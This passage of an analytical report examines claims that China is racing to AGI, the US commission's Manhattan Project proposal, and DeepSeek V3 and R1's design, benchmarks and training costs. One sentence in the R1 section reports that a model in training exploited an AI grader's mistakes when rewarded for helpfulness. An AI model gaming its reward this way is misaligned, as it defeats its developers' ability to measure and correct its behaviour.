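Lovely's evidence about China's aims was weaker than his audit. He compared the State Council's target of a 1 trillion yuan AI industry by 2030 with a market forecast of about $155 billion for China in that year, and concluded that Beijing had ordinary industrial ambitions. But the State Council set the target in 2017, before modern large language models existed, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024. Lovely also mentioned that Xi Jinping had reportedly called for dialogue and discussed AI as a global challenge, like climate change, when he met President Biden in Peru that month. He conceded that leaders have good reason to exaggerate how cooperative they are, and he didn't claim to know that China wasn't racing.

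Ball came to the same view of the report for different reasons. He considered the commission well respected and its AI chapter reasonably thorough. But the recommendation "reads to me like an insertion", he wrote, because its style didn't match the rest and the terms AGI and Manhattan Project appeared nowhere else. He suspected that some of the commissioners were testing the public's reaction. The wording does suggest haste. Ball and the trade publication MeriTalk both quoted the commissioners as defining AGI as systems that would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, while the commission's own copies now have "surpass".

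Ball's list of unanswered questions is more damaging than his guess about how the text got there. Most of the military uses in the chapter, such as autonomous drones, wouldn't need a huge general-purpose model. AGI might resemble electricity more than the bomb, and a Manhattan Project wouldn't suit a technology like electricity. It was also unclear who would choose between the companies' rival technical approaches, or whether their many foreign employees could work on the project.

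He also doubted that the United States would win a race run by governments. He quoted Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, who thought that China could build a giant data centre in about six months and fill it with a million of Nvidia's H20 chips, but that it hadn't yet made the effort to centralise. Patel was warning about what China could do, but his remark is also evidence that in late 2024 an analyst who followed the chip market closely saw no sign that Beijing was concentrating its chips for a single large project.

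In a comment that Lovely reprinted in full, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, wrote that "there is no Chinese Manhattan Project." The comment drew on the physicist Steve Hsu, who had just met investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu found little interest in an AI arms race. The people he met were confident that if the Americans achieved something important, China could catch up a few years later and profit from it. Nobody wanted to propose spending a billion dollars on one training run without clear approval from the very top.

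This is one traveller's secondhand impression, but it deserves some weight because it went against Hsu's long-standing enthusiasm for Chinese science. As far as anyone has shown since, he was right that there was no state project. But his picture of cautious researchers content to follow a few years behind didn't fit DeepSeek, which followed OpenAI into reasoning models within weeks.

Gwern's larger question was what the United States would do if it won. If it reached AGI a year before China, Gwern argued, Xi would see that AGI was possible, declare an emergency and start the race that the Americans had imagined. Washington would then have a year to sabotage the Chinese effort, bomb it, buy it off or do nothing, and Gwern doubted that anyone proposing a race had chosen among these options. Supporters could answer that a year's lead might be very valuable if AGI speeds up further research,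 but the commissioners didn't make that argument either.

### Leading, building and racing

"China is racing towards AGI" and "China wants to lead in AI" are separate claims that need different kinds of evidence. Part of the trouble is that the first sounds like a stronger version of the second.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| China wants to lead the world in AI | Official targets, with money and policies behind them | Leaders content to rely on foreign AI |
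| Chinese organisations are trying to build AGI | Stated goals, backed by research into general systems | Work confined to narrow applications |
| China is racing to AGI | Deadlines, pooled chips and other goals given up for speed | Chips and money spread over many uses, and results given away |

The 2017 plan establishes the claim about leadership, and one serious laboratory is enough to show that somebody in China is trying to build AGI. For China to be racing, the people in charge must also believe that AGI is coming fairly soon and that getting there first would be decisive, because otherwise they have no reason to hurry.

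The word "China" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the Communist Party's leaders, a company such as Alibaba, or a grant-funded professor. A laboratory founder's announcement that he wants AGI is evidence of his company's goal, but attributing the same goal to the government requires a separate argument.

### What the Chinese state has aimed for

In June 2025 RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, compared how Washington and Beijing discuss AI. According to its paper *Full Stack* (2025), people in Washington sometimes talk of a "race to AGI", while the discussion in Beijing is "less abstract" and concentrates on industry and the economy. The Chinese government wants AI to become a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. It wants AI in hospitals, farms and factories, and in newer fields such as robotics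 and self-driving cars. *Full Stack* doesn't present these plans as harmless, since Chinese leaders also want AI to strengthen the military.

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+ Initiative" (often called AI Plus), which turned Li's slogan of the year before into policy. It set targets for bringing AI into science, industry, public services, government and international cooperation, and made widespread adoption the organising principle of Chinese AI policy, according to Luong. The plan is stronger evidence of China's priorities than public statements about farming, which a government could use to hide a race to AGI. Ministries and provinces act on documents like this, so a leadership that secretly cared most about AGI would be sending its own officials in the wrong direction.

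Even so, AI Plus shows the government's priorities but doesn't rule out other efforts. Its goals for science leave room for research on more general systems. A government can also pursue adoption and AGI together, particularly if private companies pay for most of the AGI work.

The Chinese state spreads its support for AI widely. RAND describes an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, state-backed laboratories in cities from Shanghai to Shenzhen, and vouchers that help companies pay for computing. Beijing's city government subsidises purchases of Chinese AI chips and wants its AI data centres to run entirely on domestic technology by 2027, as USCC had reported. A national network is meant to pool the computing power of public and private data centres, with the stated purpose of giving more users across the country access to it. A country racing to AGI would presumably give its scarcest chips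 to its best laboratory, but RAND found that the state allocated AI chips to companies inefficiently.

The largest Chinese models are also trained with much less computing power than the largest American ones. Luong compared the biggest training runs of 2025 with public estimates. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 33 times as many as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which took about 1.5 × 10²⁵.

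How much this reveals about China's intentions depends on why its training runs were small. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's focus on efficiency, adoption and robots came partly from Beijing's priorities and partly from a shortage of chips and capital. Luong called it "an open question" whether the cause was preference or necessity. If the shortage is the main cause, Chinese companies would build enormous models as soon as they could get the chips. China might then want to race to AGI even though its spending shows that it isn't moving fast.

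Chan had made the same case the month before in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026). His judgement is well informed, but journalists and officials who cite both the commentary and the testimony are citing it twice. He argued that Chinese leaders were competing on things other than AGI, such as how cheaply a model runs and how many businesses use it, and never claimed that they lacked ambition.

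China's willingness to share its models is better evidence of whether it is racing to AGI than its spending is. Most leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, and the state supports the practice. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world would be unlikely to let its companies share each advance with the Americans. But publishing weights also helps a country that is behind, because it attracts developers and spreads the country's products abroad, so Beijing might allow it for now and stop it later. If Beijing ordered the best laboratories to stop publishing, that would be one of the clearest signs that the leadership had changed its mind about AGI.

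Other arguments against a race are weaker. An article in The Wire China argues that China "is not presently racing towards AGI", citing the country's work on an AI law and its interest in cooperating on risks. But a government can regulate chatbots and attend safety conferences while racing to build AGI.

### Companies and researchers

The case for a race looks much stronger when companies are included. DeepSeek's declared aim is AGI. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, saw imitation as China's real shortcoming, which suggests he does not plan to follow a few years behind. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, went further in September 2025, saying that "AGI is a certainty" and that "the ultimate goal" was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

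Wu also had a commercial motive. Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business and had promised heavy spending on AI, which is easier to defend to shareholders if superintelligence is on the way. American executives have the same incentive. But a company can believe claims that serve its interests, and if several well-funded laboratories are trying to build AGI, it matters less whether the Politburo ordered them to.

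The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, argues that the state and companies cannot be separated so neatly. Under what Chinese officials call the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. In the foundation's view, anyone who assumes that the Party is indifferent to AGI overlooks this system. It takes DeepSeek's R1 and Wu's speech as signs that the Party-state now considers general intelligence "both attainable and necessary".

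It is right that the state lays foundations that an AGI project could use. But its two pieces of evidence for a race are a model from a private company and a speech by a chief executive, and both show what companies wanted. The Carnegie Endowment observed in July 2025 that Chinese leaders were "seemingly surprised" by their own developers' success with R1. If those leaders had ordered a race, they would have been expecting such a result, or at least waiting for it.

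DeepSeek's success gave Chinese leaders new confidence and may have led them to take AGI more seriously. If so, the claim that China was racing to AGI, which had little support in November 2024, could have become more accurate a year later. That would not show that Helberg was right, because he was describing the situation at the time he spoke.

William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) make the strongest claim that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. In a paper on AI in Wuhan, written after the DeepSeek releases, they called AGI "a goal shared by other Chinese companies, institutes, and the national government". They saw DeepSeek as confirmation that the United States and China were racing to build it. They had been studying Chinese research on general AI since at least 2022, so their view was not just a reaction to the DeepSeek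 news.

They also challenge the evidence from spending. They argue that ever-larger language models may not be the only route to AGI, or even the best one. If Chinese institutes are trying another route, the size of Alibaba's training runs is a poor measure of how hard China is trying. This is the best reason to keep the question open, but it also makes the claim harder to test, because nobody knows what progress along an unproven route would look like or how much it should cost.

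Countries can also share a goal without racing to reach it, as many governments do with curing cancer. Hannas and his colleagues make a good case that people in China are trying to build AGI with official encouragement, but a weaker one that the national leadership is hurrying to build it before the Americans do.

Some of the disagreement comes from translation. Translators render the Chinese term 通用人工智能 either literally, as "general artificial intelligence", or as "AGI". Luong, citing earlier work by Hannas and colleagues, explains that in Chinese documents the term means AI with broad abilities and doesn't equate those abilities with human intelligence. A translator who chooses "AGI" can therefore make a plan for versatile industrial software look like a plan for AGI.

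But Luong adds that such systems might be comparable to humans in "some or all domains", and a system comparable in all domains would be AGI by most definitions. The term is loose enough to cover both a factory's planning software and Wu's ambitions, so counting how often it appears in official documents proves very little. The only way to tell what it means in a given document is to check what that document funds.

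Luong's career shows how the commission's thinking developed. She testified in 2024 as an outside expert on China's investment in technology, and by March 2026 she was one of the commission's senior policy analysts. In a staff paper for the commission, she treats American AGI and Chinese "general AI" as different goals and describes China as having a "fundamentally different theory of how AI leadership is won". Had the commissioners accepted that analysis in 2024, they would have had trouble arguing that the United States was in a race with China to AGI.

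### The intelligence agencies' wording

The US intelligence agencies, which seem the likeliest source for a claim about another government's secret aims, have been more careful in public than Helberg. In the Annual Threat Assessment of March 2025, they wrote that China sought to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, according to *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*, a Reuters story in BusinessWorld.

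A year later, the agencies repeated their earlier charge. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard's written statement to the Senate called China "the most capable competitor" and said in the same sentence that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030" (ODNI, 2026). The first phrase, which sounds milder than the 2025 wording, was the one that made the news. Defense One quoted it alongside the agencies' description of AI as a "defining technology for the 21st century".

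| Who | When | What China is said to be doing |
|---|---|---|
| Helberg, of the USCC | November 2024 | Racing towards AGI |
| Intelligence agencies | March 2025 | Seeking to displace the US as the top AI power by 2030 |
| Gabbard, for the agencies | March 2026 | The most capable competitor, aiming to displace the US as global AI leader by 2030 |

Gabbard's statement doesn't mention AGI. She was speaking about leadership, and the agencies could cite a published Chinese target for that, although "displace" adds a hostility that the State Council's text lacks. Her next sentence begins "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", which makes more sense with a "not" in it, so quoting it as a forecast would be a mistake.

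The agencies may know more than they publish. But they have not been reluctant to warn about China, and in March 2025 they were writing just after the DeepSeek releases, when many people would have been receptive to a warning about AGI. If they had firm evidence of a state race to AGI, it is a little odd that their director did not mention it in a public statement on national threats a year later.

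### Secrecy

The public report's lack of evidence for a race to AGI doesn't prove that the commissioners had none. Such a race would presumably be secret, and the commissioners received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex. The examples of briefing topics in their letter to Congress include Hong Kong, Taiwan and China's overhead surveillance, but not AI, though the list was only a selection.

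Kuiken's account makes secret proof of a Chinese race less likely. He told Axios that he had urged his fellow commissioners to expect a surprise at any moment about "how advanced China is". He added that "we shouldn't rely on the intelligence community" to announce that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. He was asking his colleagues to act without an intelligence report about a Chinese race, and he wouldn't have needed to argue for that if he had one.

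Kuiken's advice proved accurate as a prediction, since DeepSeek surprised Washington within ten weeks of the report. But the surprise was about how good Chinese models were, and his advice doesn't help determine what Chinese leaders want.

A little probability shows how far secrecy can stretch the evidence. Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that China has a secret AGI programme, and let *h* be the chance that such a programme would stay hidden from a search. Assume that searchers find nothing if there is no programme. When they look and find nothing, the probability that the programme exists becomes

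$$p' = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1 - p)}$$

Someone might start by putting the chance that China has a secret AGI programme at 20%. If such a programme would have an even chance of staying hidden, finding no sign of it lowers the estimate to about 11%. If China could hide it nine times in ten, the estimate falls only to about 18%, and with perfect secrecy it stays at 20%. It is therefore a mistake to grow more certain because nothing has turned up, however good China's secrecy might be. American analysts made something close to this mistake during the missile gap, when they wouldn't count the failure to find missile bases as evidence that there were none.

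The value of *h* depends on the kind of programme. A training run on the scale of Grok 4 would be hard to hide, because it needs a vast number of chips, the electricity to run them and a team of well-known engineers, and US officials already try to track China's chips. A small group working on an unusual approach at a research institute could escape notice for years, and Hannas and his colleagues warn that the United States has no reliable system for following Chinese AI. The lack of visible evidence therefore counts heavily against a giant secret project but much less against scattered research.

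Kuiken could make a better argument that doesn't depend on what China is doing. If the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, even a small chance of a Chinese programme might justify an expensive American one. Governments often insure against unlikely disasters. His remark that he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" suggests that his actual view was close to this.

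But this kind of insurance changes the risk it covers, because a Chinese official could apply the same reasoning. He would assume that the United States could surprise China at any time, and would not wait for his own intelligence service to confirm it. He would also have much better evidence than Kuiken had, since a commission created by Congress had publicly called for an American race to AGI as its first recommendation.

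## December 2024 and January 2025: what DeepSeek released, how it worked and what it cost

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and published the weights of both. V3 is a general chat model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and many of the strange cost figures that circulated afterwards came from confusing the two.

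High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, funded DeepSeek alone because outside investors worried that DeepSeek had no business model, according to a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, excerpted in Climateer Investing (2025). Most of what outsiders know about the models comes from DeepSeek's own papers. Outsiders can use the published weights to check the designs and test results, but not the spending.

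### How V3 saved computing power

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a "dense" language model, which means it uses all 405 billion of its parameters to process each token it reads or writes. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes this design, called a mixture of experts, in detail.

In nearly all of V3's 61 layers, most of the parameters sit in 256 blocks called "experts". A small router scores how well each expert suits the token and selects the eight with the highest scores. Their outputs are then added up, with more weight given to higher scores. One further expert processes every token. The model can therefore store a great deal while doing fairly little computation for each token.

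Routers tend to overuse a few experts, overloading some chips and leaving others idle. Developers usually correct this by penalising uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at predicting text. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bonus affects only which experts the router selects, so it doesn't distort their output.

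V3 also needs less memory to generate text. To avoid reprocessing earlier tokens each time it generates a new one, a model stores two lists of numbers for each token in every layer. At V3's size, the standard method would store 128 × 128 × 2 = 32,768 numbers per token per layer. V3 compresses these into 512 and adds 64 that track position, for a total of 576, or about 57 times fewer. Many competing models already used simpler methods to reduce this memory, so V3's advantage over them was smaller. The compression mostly makes the model cheaper to run, so it explains DeepSeek's low prices more than its low training cost.

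The low training cost depended more on 8-bit arithmetic. Developers usually train with 16-bit numbers, and switching to 8 bits in theory doubles a chip's speed. But an 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so rounding errors build up, and one unusually large number can make rounding coarser for all the numbers that share its scale. DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, so an outlier affected only its own group. They also moved running totals into a more precise format after every 128 multiplications, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products. They kept attention, the routers and a few other sensitive parts at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

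The engineers' other big problem was moving data between chips, which the export controls had made harder. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so tokens constantly had to travel between them. Without changes, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. The engineers scheduled the work so that the chips processed one batch of text while data for another was in transit. They also limited each token to four machines and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to handle traffic so that the rest could keep calculating. These changes took a lot of engineering time.

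The export controls explain only part of that. The H800 had slower links between chips within a machine. But the slowest links in DeepSeek's cluster ran between machines, and American laboratories with unrestricted chips face that bottleneck too.

DeepSeek tested V3 against the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Test (% correct) | V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
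|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 9.3 | 16.0 | 23.3 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 38.8 | 50.8 | 24.5 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 17.1 |

V3 was clearly better than Llama, the strongest American open-weight model, and roughly level with the two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was well ahead on science and software. V3 had a big lead in mathematics, but DeepSeek had trained the finished model partly on worked solutions from an unreleased version of R1, which gave it some of a reasoning model's skill. GPT-4o and Claude were ordinary chat models.

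### R1-Zero and R1

Developers usually teach a model to reason by training it to imitate worked solutions. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human examples might limit a model, so they tried training one without them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this experiment, called R1-Zero, in which they trained the raw V3 base model only by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error with rewards.

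For each question, the model writes 16 attempts. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. A correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains. There is a second reward for setting out the working in the required format. The training software then grades each attempt against the other 15:

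$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r* is the reward and *A* is the "advantage", which determines how strongly the software reinforces that attempt. Suppose four of the 16 attempts are correct and all of them follow the format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The software adjusts the parameters to make text like the correct attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely, and it limits how far each update can go. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question, so the problems have to be ones it solves only some of the time.

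DeepSeek had used this method before. It needs less computing power than the standard method, in which developers train a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the rewards.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. Its answers also grew longer, and it started checking its work and trying other approaches. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training but became common after step 8,000.

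Nobody had shown R1-Zero how to do this during the reinforcement learning, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its base model had already been trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, including examples of step-by-step reasoning. Some of the web pages in its training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, which matters to the later dispute over copying. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened habits the base model already had. That would still be a striking result, but it would make the quality of the base model more important.

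The method also depends on answers that a program can check. DeepSeek's researchers avoided using another AI model to grade the reasoning problems, because a model in training learns to exploit its grader's mistakes. They saw this happen when they used such a grader to reward helpfulness. No simple program can recognise a good essay or sound legal advice, so success in mathematics didn't guarantee similar gains elsewhere.

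R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. To produce R1, the researchers first trained the V3 base model on a few thousand cleaned-up examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing and other ordinary tasks, and retrained the base model on the combined set. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness as well as correct answers.

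| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500, mathematics (%) | 95.9 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (%) | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider, editing code in several languages (%) | 12.2 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (%) | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

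The extra stages made R1 much better at programming and much more pleasant to use, but they added little in mathematics and lowered its science score by four points. R1-Zero, trained without any human demonstrations of reasoning, had already matched o1 on the science questions and come within two points of it on both mathematics tests.

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and on some coding tests. The 0.6-point difference on AIME, which has 30 questions, is less than one question. R1 was far behind on factual questions. The o1 scores are OpenAI's own, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the two companies may not have tested in exactly the same way. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that their filters can't catch reworded test questions in the training data, which could have raised R1's scores on older benchmarks.

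Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models without knowing which is which, provided some evidence independent of DeepSeek. By 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in a ranking that corrects for length and formatting. The votes measure which answers people prefer, not whether they are correct.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's engineers gave V3's training cost in a short table in their technical report:

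| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, and at $3 the same run would have cost $8.4 million. The engineers wrote that the total covered only V3's "official training" and excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and counts hardware only as notional rent. DeepSeek disclosed most of this from the start, so people who treated $5.6 million as the cost of building a frontier laboratory can't fairly blame the company.

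The number of chip-hours is the part worth checking, and a rule of thumb makes that possible. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. For a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}$$

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for this stage, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, so each chip would have had to perform about 340 trillion useful operations per second. The technology newsletter Stratechery puts the combined capacity of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s at 3.97 billion billion 8-bit operations per second, or about 1,940 trillion per chip. DeepSeek needed about 18% of that. At 16-bit speed, which is half as fast, it would have needed about 35%. The rule omits some of the work, but the chips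 had ample spare capacity for it.

The claim is therefore physically possible and doesn't require unusual efficiency. It remains unproven because only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used, although anyone can count the parameters in the published weights. If the company had secretly trained on twice as much text in the same number of hours, each chip would have needed 35% of its 8-bit capacity, which is also possible. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* arrives at the same 2.66 million hours by multiplying the reported time per trillion tokens by the number of tokens. Both inputs come from DeepSeek, so this confirms only the company's arithmetic.

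R1's cost remained unknown until September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. Guo and colleagues reported 101,000 H800 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating training data and 41,000 for R1. At $2 an hour, those 147,000 hours come to $294,000, which covers only turning the V3 base model into R1. Adding V3's training cost brings the total for the final runs behind both models to about $5.9 million, excluding pilot experiments with a smaller model on A100 chips.

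DeepSeek added reasoning to an existing model for $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million that V3's final training run had cost. The smaller figure is a better guide to how fast other laboratories could follow, because a laboratory that already had a good base model could afford to copy the method, and DeepSeek had just released such a model for free.

### Fifty thousand chips

On 31 January 2025, SemiAnalysis published far higher figures in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report on DeepSeek's true training costs. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20, and put the company's investment in servers at about $1.6 billion. *DeepSeek's True Training Cost* (Tsai, 2025) quotes a news report that gives the breakdown of the chips as 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and an unspecified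 number of H20s.

SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 chips is less certain than the headlines suggested. The firm wrote "we believe" about that number and used "confident" only for a lower figure, more than $500 million spent on chips. It credited its chart to its own research and to Lennart Heim, a specialist in computing power. SemiAnalysis follows the chip trade closely and may well have had good sources, but outsiders have no purchase records to check the estimate against. DeepSeek also shared its chips with High-Flyer, which used some of them for financial modelling.

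Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, had publicly made another version of the claim, that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. That would have been a serious breach of the export controls. Stratechery guessed that Wang was relying on a November 2024 post in which Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, mentioned "over 50k Hopper GPUs". If so, Wang's claim and the SemiAnalysis report were not independent, and Wang had also described a mixture of chips as if they were all H100s, the most powerful kind.

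If the 30,000 chips that Tsai's breakdown leaves over were all H20s, each had only about 15% of an H100's processing power. The whole collection would have had the raw power of about 24,500 H100s, roughly half of what Wang described. H20s are better suited to running models than to training them, so DeepSeek's training capacity was probably smaller still.

The $1.6 billion and $5.6 million figures are compatible because the first covers all the hardware and the second covers one training run. If SemiAnalysis was right, V3's final run used 4% of the chips for about two months, or well under 1% of their total capacity for a year. Experiments, serving customers and High-Flyer's trading could account for much of the rest. The estimate may also have been too high, or many of the chips may have arrived after V3 was finished.

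### Was V3 on the trend?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known argument that V3 was nothing extraordinary. In an essay at the end of January, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he accepted that DeepSeek had come close to American frontier models in some respects and at lower cost, but said this was to be expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet should already have been three to four times cheaper to train. He also thought V3 was worse than those models by a factor of about two in training effort. Together, these factors would make V3 about eight times cheaper to train, which he called "totally normal", as Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* reports.

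Amodei had an interest in concluding that DeepSeek had only kept up with a trend. Anthropic sells models that compete with DeepSeek's, and a few weeks earlier he had argued for tighter export controls on chips. A Chinese breakthrough on weaker chips would have made those controls look futile. He wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the controls even more important.

Amodei did supply some evidence. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train" and that Anthropic had trained it nine to 12 months earlier, details that Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had not seen anywhere else. Over that period, a fourfold annual fall in cost makes a model 2.8 to 4 times cheaper, and Amodei's factor of two for quality raises the range to between 5.7 and 8. If "a few" means $30 million, Sonnet cost 5.4 times as much as V3, which puts V3 almost exactly on the trend. At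 $50 million, Sonnet cost nine times as much, which puts V3 slightly ahead.

The argument passes this test, but its figures are so loose that it could hardly have failed. It also relies heavily on the factor of two. DeepSeek's own results suggest that this factor was fair for Claude, which was better than V3 at science and software, but less fair for GPT-4o, which V3 beat on most tests. Without that factor, the trend would explain only a threefold or fourfold saving.

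V3 looks much more impressive when compared with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released only five months earlier. Llama uses 11 times as many parameters for each token, so training it on V3's 14.8 trillion tokens at DeepSeek's cost per operation would have cost about $58 million. By this calculation V3 was about 11 times cheaper to train, whereas Amodei's trend predicts less than a twofold saving in five months. V3 also scored higher on most tests. Meta's choice of a dense design, which is expensive for the ability it delivers, explains part of the difference. But Llama was the best American model whose workings outsiders could examine, so people who lacked Amodei's access to Anthropic's private figures had good reason to be astonished.

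PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei's essay also placed V3 close to American models seven to ten months older, which fits the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. His claim that DeepSeek's total spending was not so different from that of American laboratories deserves less trust, because DeepSeek is a private company and the comparison can be no more reliable than the estimates of how many chips it had.

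### New, expected and misreported

Readers of DeepSeek's earlier papers could have expected much of V3. Its mixture-of-experts design and compressed memory came from V2, released in May 2024. *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on building new models from DeepSeek's weights, describes V2 as the strongest open-weight model of its type at release. R1 could also have been expected, since DeepSeek had put a preview online in November 2024. S&P Global objected to claims of a sudden shift in world leadership, partly because they ignored how long Chinese laboratories had been speeding up.

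V3's main novelty was training with 8-bit numbers on such a large scale, which DeepSeek's engineers believed nobody had shown to work before. R1-Zero was the more important advance. OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked, but it hid o1's full reasoning and didn't publish its training method. DeepSeek published its method, the weights and the reasoning. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, called R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1". On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a repost of Amodei's essay, quoted that verdict and asked whether he was playing down R1-Zero on purpose. The suspicion is reasonable, because an argument about V3's training cost doesn't explain R1-Zero. It is also possible that the big American laboratories already knew the method worked and had kept it to themselves.

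By September 2025, outside researchers were trying to improve other models with the same techniques and to extend those techniques beyond mathematics and coding. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) quotes one of them as saying that the evidence for pure reinforcement learning was now "fairly clear".

Most of the misreporting was about costs. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* attributed V3's training cost to R1, then contrasted it with "true costs" of $1.6 billion, a figure that covered the company's entire stock of servers. Eight months later, Heise's *Deepseek-R1* described the $294,000 as significantly lower than previous estimates, although the earlier figure was for training V3 and the new one was for the work that came after it. SemiAnalysis complained about a different error, the popular story that DeepSeek was a hedge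 fund's "side project".

Other reports confused cost with price. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies to ever reach profitability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called R1 about 27 times cheaper than o1. That matches the prices the two companies charged customers, which were $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 and $60 for o1. The ratio doesn't measure what either company spent on training.

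## January to April 2025: how Washington and Silicon Valley read DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, and official Washington took little notice for a week. The Chinese government paid attention sooner. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was in Beijing on the day of the release, and Radio Free Asia (2025) reported that Premier Li Qiang had asked for his opinions on the government's draft annual work report.

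Over the next week ordinary Americans discovered DeepSeek's iPhone app, which by Monday 27 January had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, wiping nearly $600 billion off its value. Share prices partly recovered later in the week. Nvidia went on to regain most of the loss, according to Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. His March 2025 report, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, is one of the most thorough early accounts of the episode.

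By 20 January, anyone could read DeepSeek's papers and download the weights, and the $5.6 million training figure had been public for almost a month. The panic therefore followed the app's popularity more than any new information about the technology. Amodei thought people should have taken notice of V3 in December.

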